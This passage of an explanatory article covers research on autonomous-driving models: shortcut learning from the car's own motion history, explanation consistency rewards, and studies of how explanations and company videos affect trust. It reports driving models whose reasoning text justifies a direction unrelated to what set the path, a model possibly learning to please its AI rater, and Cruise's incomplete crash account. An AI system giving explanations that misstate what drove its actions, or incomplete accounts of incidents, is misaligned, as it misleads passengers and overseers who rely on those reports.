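The car's recorded speed can mislead a network in the same way. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) reports that a stationary car in the training data is usually still stationary a moment later. A network that learns this pattern may stop correctly and then fail to set off again.

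Researchers have tried several remedies. De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could use different combinations of inputs, then chose among the combinations by letting the network act or by asking an expert. They tested this on video games and simple control tasks, not on roads. For Waymo's *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale hid the car's past motion in half of the training examples so that the network could not simply continue it. Closed-loop training exposes a model to the results of its own decisions, and NVIDIA now supports it with its AlpaGym software.

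The problem persists in models that generate explanations for their decisions. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models on about 50,000 examples, leaving out different inputs.

| What the model had | Closed-loop score at 3 s |
|---|---|
| Cameras, reasoning text, and the car's motion and route | 92.4 |
| The car's motion and route only | 92.5 |
| Cameras and reasoning text only | 79.2 |

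The model without cameras scored as well as the model with all the inputs. This shows a weakness in the test as well as in the model, because continuing the current movement is often good enough for three seconds. The other vehicles also repeated their recorded movements instead of reacting.

The researchers then mirrored the car's past movement from left to right, and the planned path changed direction to match the false history. In every sample they inspected, the reasoning text still correctly justified the original direction, so readers could not tell from it what had determined the path. Song and colleagues trained these models themselves, so companies' systems may behave differently.

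### Training models to give consistent reasons

Foutter and colleagues tried to improve the explanations during training. They built a second model, Pinocchio, that checks whether the steps from the scene description to the justification, the chosen manoeuvre and the path are consistent. The driving model gets a higher reward when they are.

On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, all the steps were consistent in 61% of Pinocchio's outputs, compared with 43% for a model trained mainly for accurate paths. Pinocchio's average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 m compared with 4.17 m. Google's Gemini model rated the consistency and had also labelled Pinocchio's training examples, so Pinocchio may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates as consistent. Gemini's ratings matched those of most human annotators in roughly 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the step.

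It is also easier to make an explanation consistent than to make it faithful. A model can calculate its path from its motion history and still generate an explanation in which every step is consistent.

The team then painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model responded correctly in both text and path in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. The difference, which the team describes as a 1.6-fold improvement, could easily be due to chance.

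### Do explanations change people's trust?

Several studies have found that explanations affect how people feel about an automated car. In *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019), 32 people rode in a driving simulator that gave no explanation, explained each action beforehand, explained it afterwards, or let them approve it. Trust was higher when the explanation came before the action, but anxiety did not differ. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest effect on anxiety.

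The content of an explanation also matters. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Koo, Kwac and colleagues tested messages in a simulated car that braked automatically. Drivers preferred messages that gave only a reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", and drove better with them than with messages that only described the action. Messages that gave both the reason and the action led to the safest driving but made drivers feel worse.

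For *Investigating the Importance of Trust on Adopting an Autonomous Vehicle*, Choi and Ji (2015) surveyed 552 drivers and found that those who expected self-driving cars to be more transparent also trusted them more. But people who already trust the technology may assume it is transparent, so the survey can't show which came first.

Higher trust is useful only if the car deserves it. Suppose passengers are willing to rely on a good system in 60% of situations and on a faulty one in 50%, and fluent explanations raise these figures to 80% and 75%. Passengers now trust both systems more, but they are worse at telling them apart. To test whether explanations improve passengers' judgment of when to trust a car, researchers would have to include cars that drive badly and check whether people rely on those cars less when given explanations.

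In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues showed 232 people simulated drives in which some of the explanations contained errors. The errors reduced people's comfort in relying on the car and their confidence in its driving ability, although the driving was identical. That reaction is reasonable for a model like Alpamayo-1.5, where a wrong explanation can lead to a wrong path. It is less reasonable for ORION, where the meaning of the explanation has little effect on the path.

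The effect of disclosing an incident on trust is harder to measure. Polls by AAA, the US motoring organisation, found that the share of drivers too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, shortly after the Tempe crash. The rise was probably a reaction to the crash and its news coverage, but the polls can't separate that reaction from the effect of what Uber disclosed. An experiment could separate the two by giving everyone the same facts about a crash and varying only whether they came promptly from the company or later from a regulator. Cruise's incomplete account of the San Francisco dragging makes that difference worth measuring.

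### What a company's clip can establish

Companies also try to build trust by releasing videos of their cars avoiding collisions. An unaltered clip shows that a car made that manoeuvre at least once, which refutes any claim that the car can't do it. The clip may also show roughly how much time the car had to react.

A clip is much weaker evidence of how well the car usually drives. Suppose one company's cars avoid 99 of every 100 pedestrians who step out suddenly, and another's avoid 60. Both companies could release ten impressive videos, and viewers couldn't tell from these which company has the safer cars. They would also need to know how many events each company chose from and what happened in the rest.

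Where a clip starts also affects how viewers judge the car. A last-second swerve around a cyclist looks skilful, but it may have been necessary only because the car approached too fast, and a video that begins two seconds before the swerve doesn't show that. A caption that credits the car with anticipating the cyclist is a claim about cause, and viewers can't check it, or a reasoning text, without the log.

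Clips would be better evidence if someone outside the company chose them. A reviewer could pick a few hundred events at random from all those in which a pedestrian entered the car's path, and publish the video of every one. Most of the videos would be uneventful, and a company confident in its cars should have little reason to object to publishing them.
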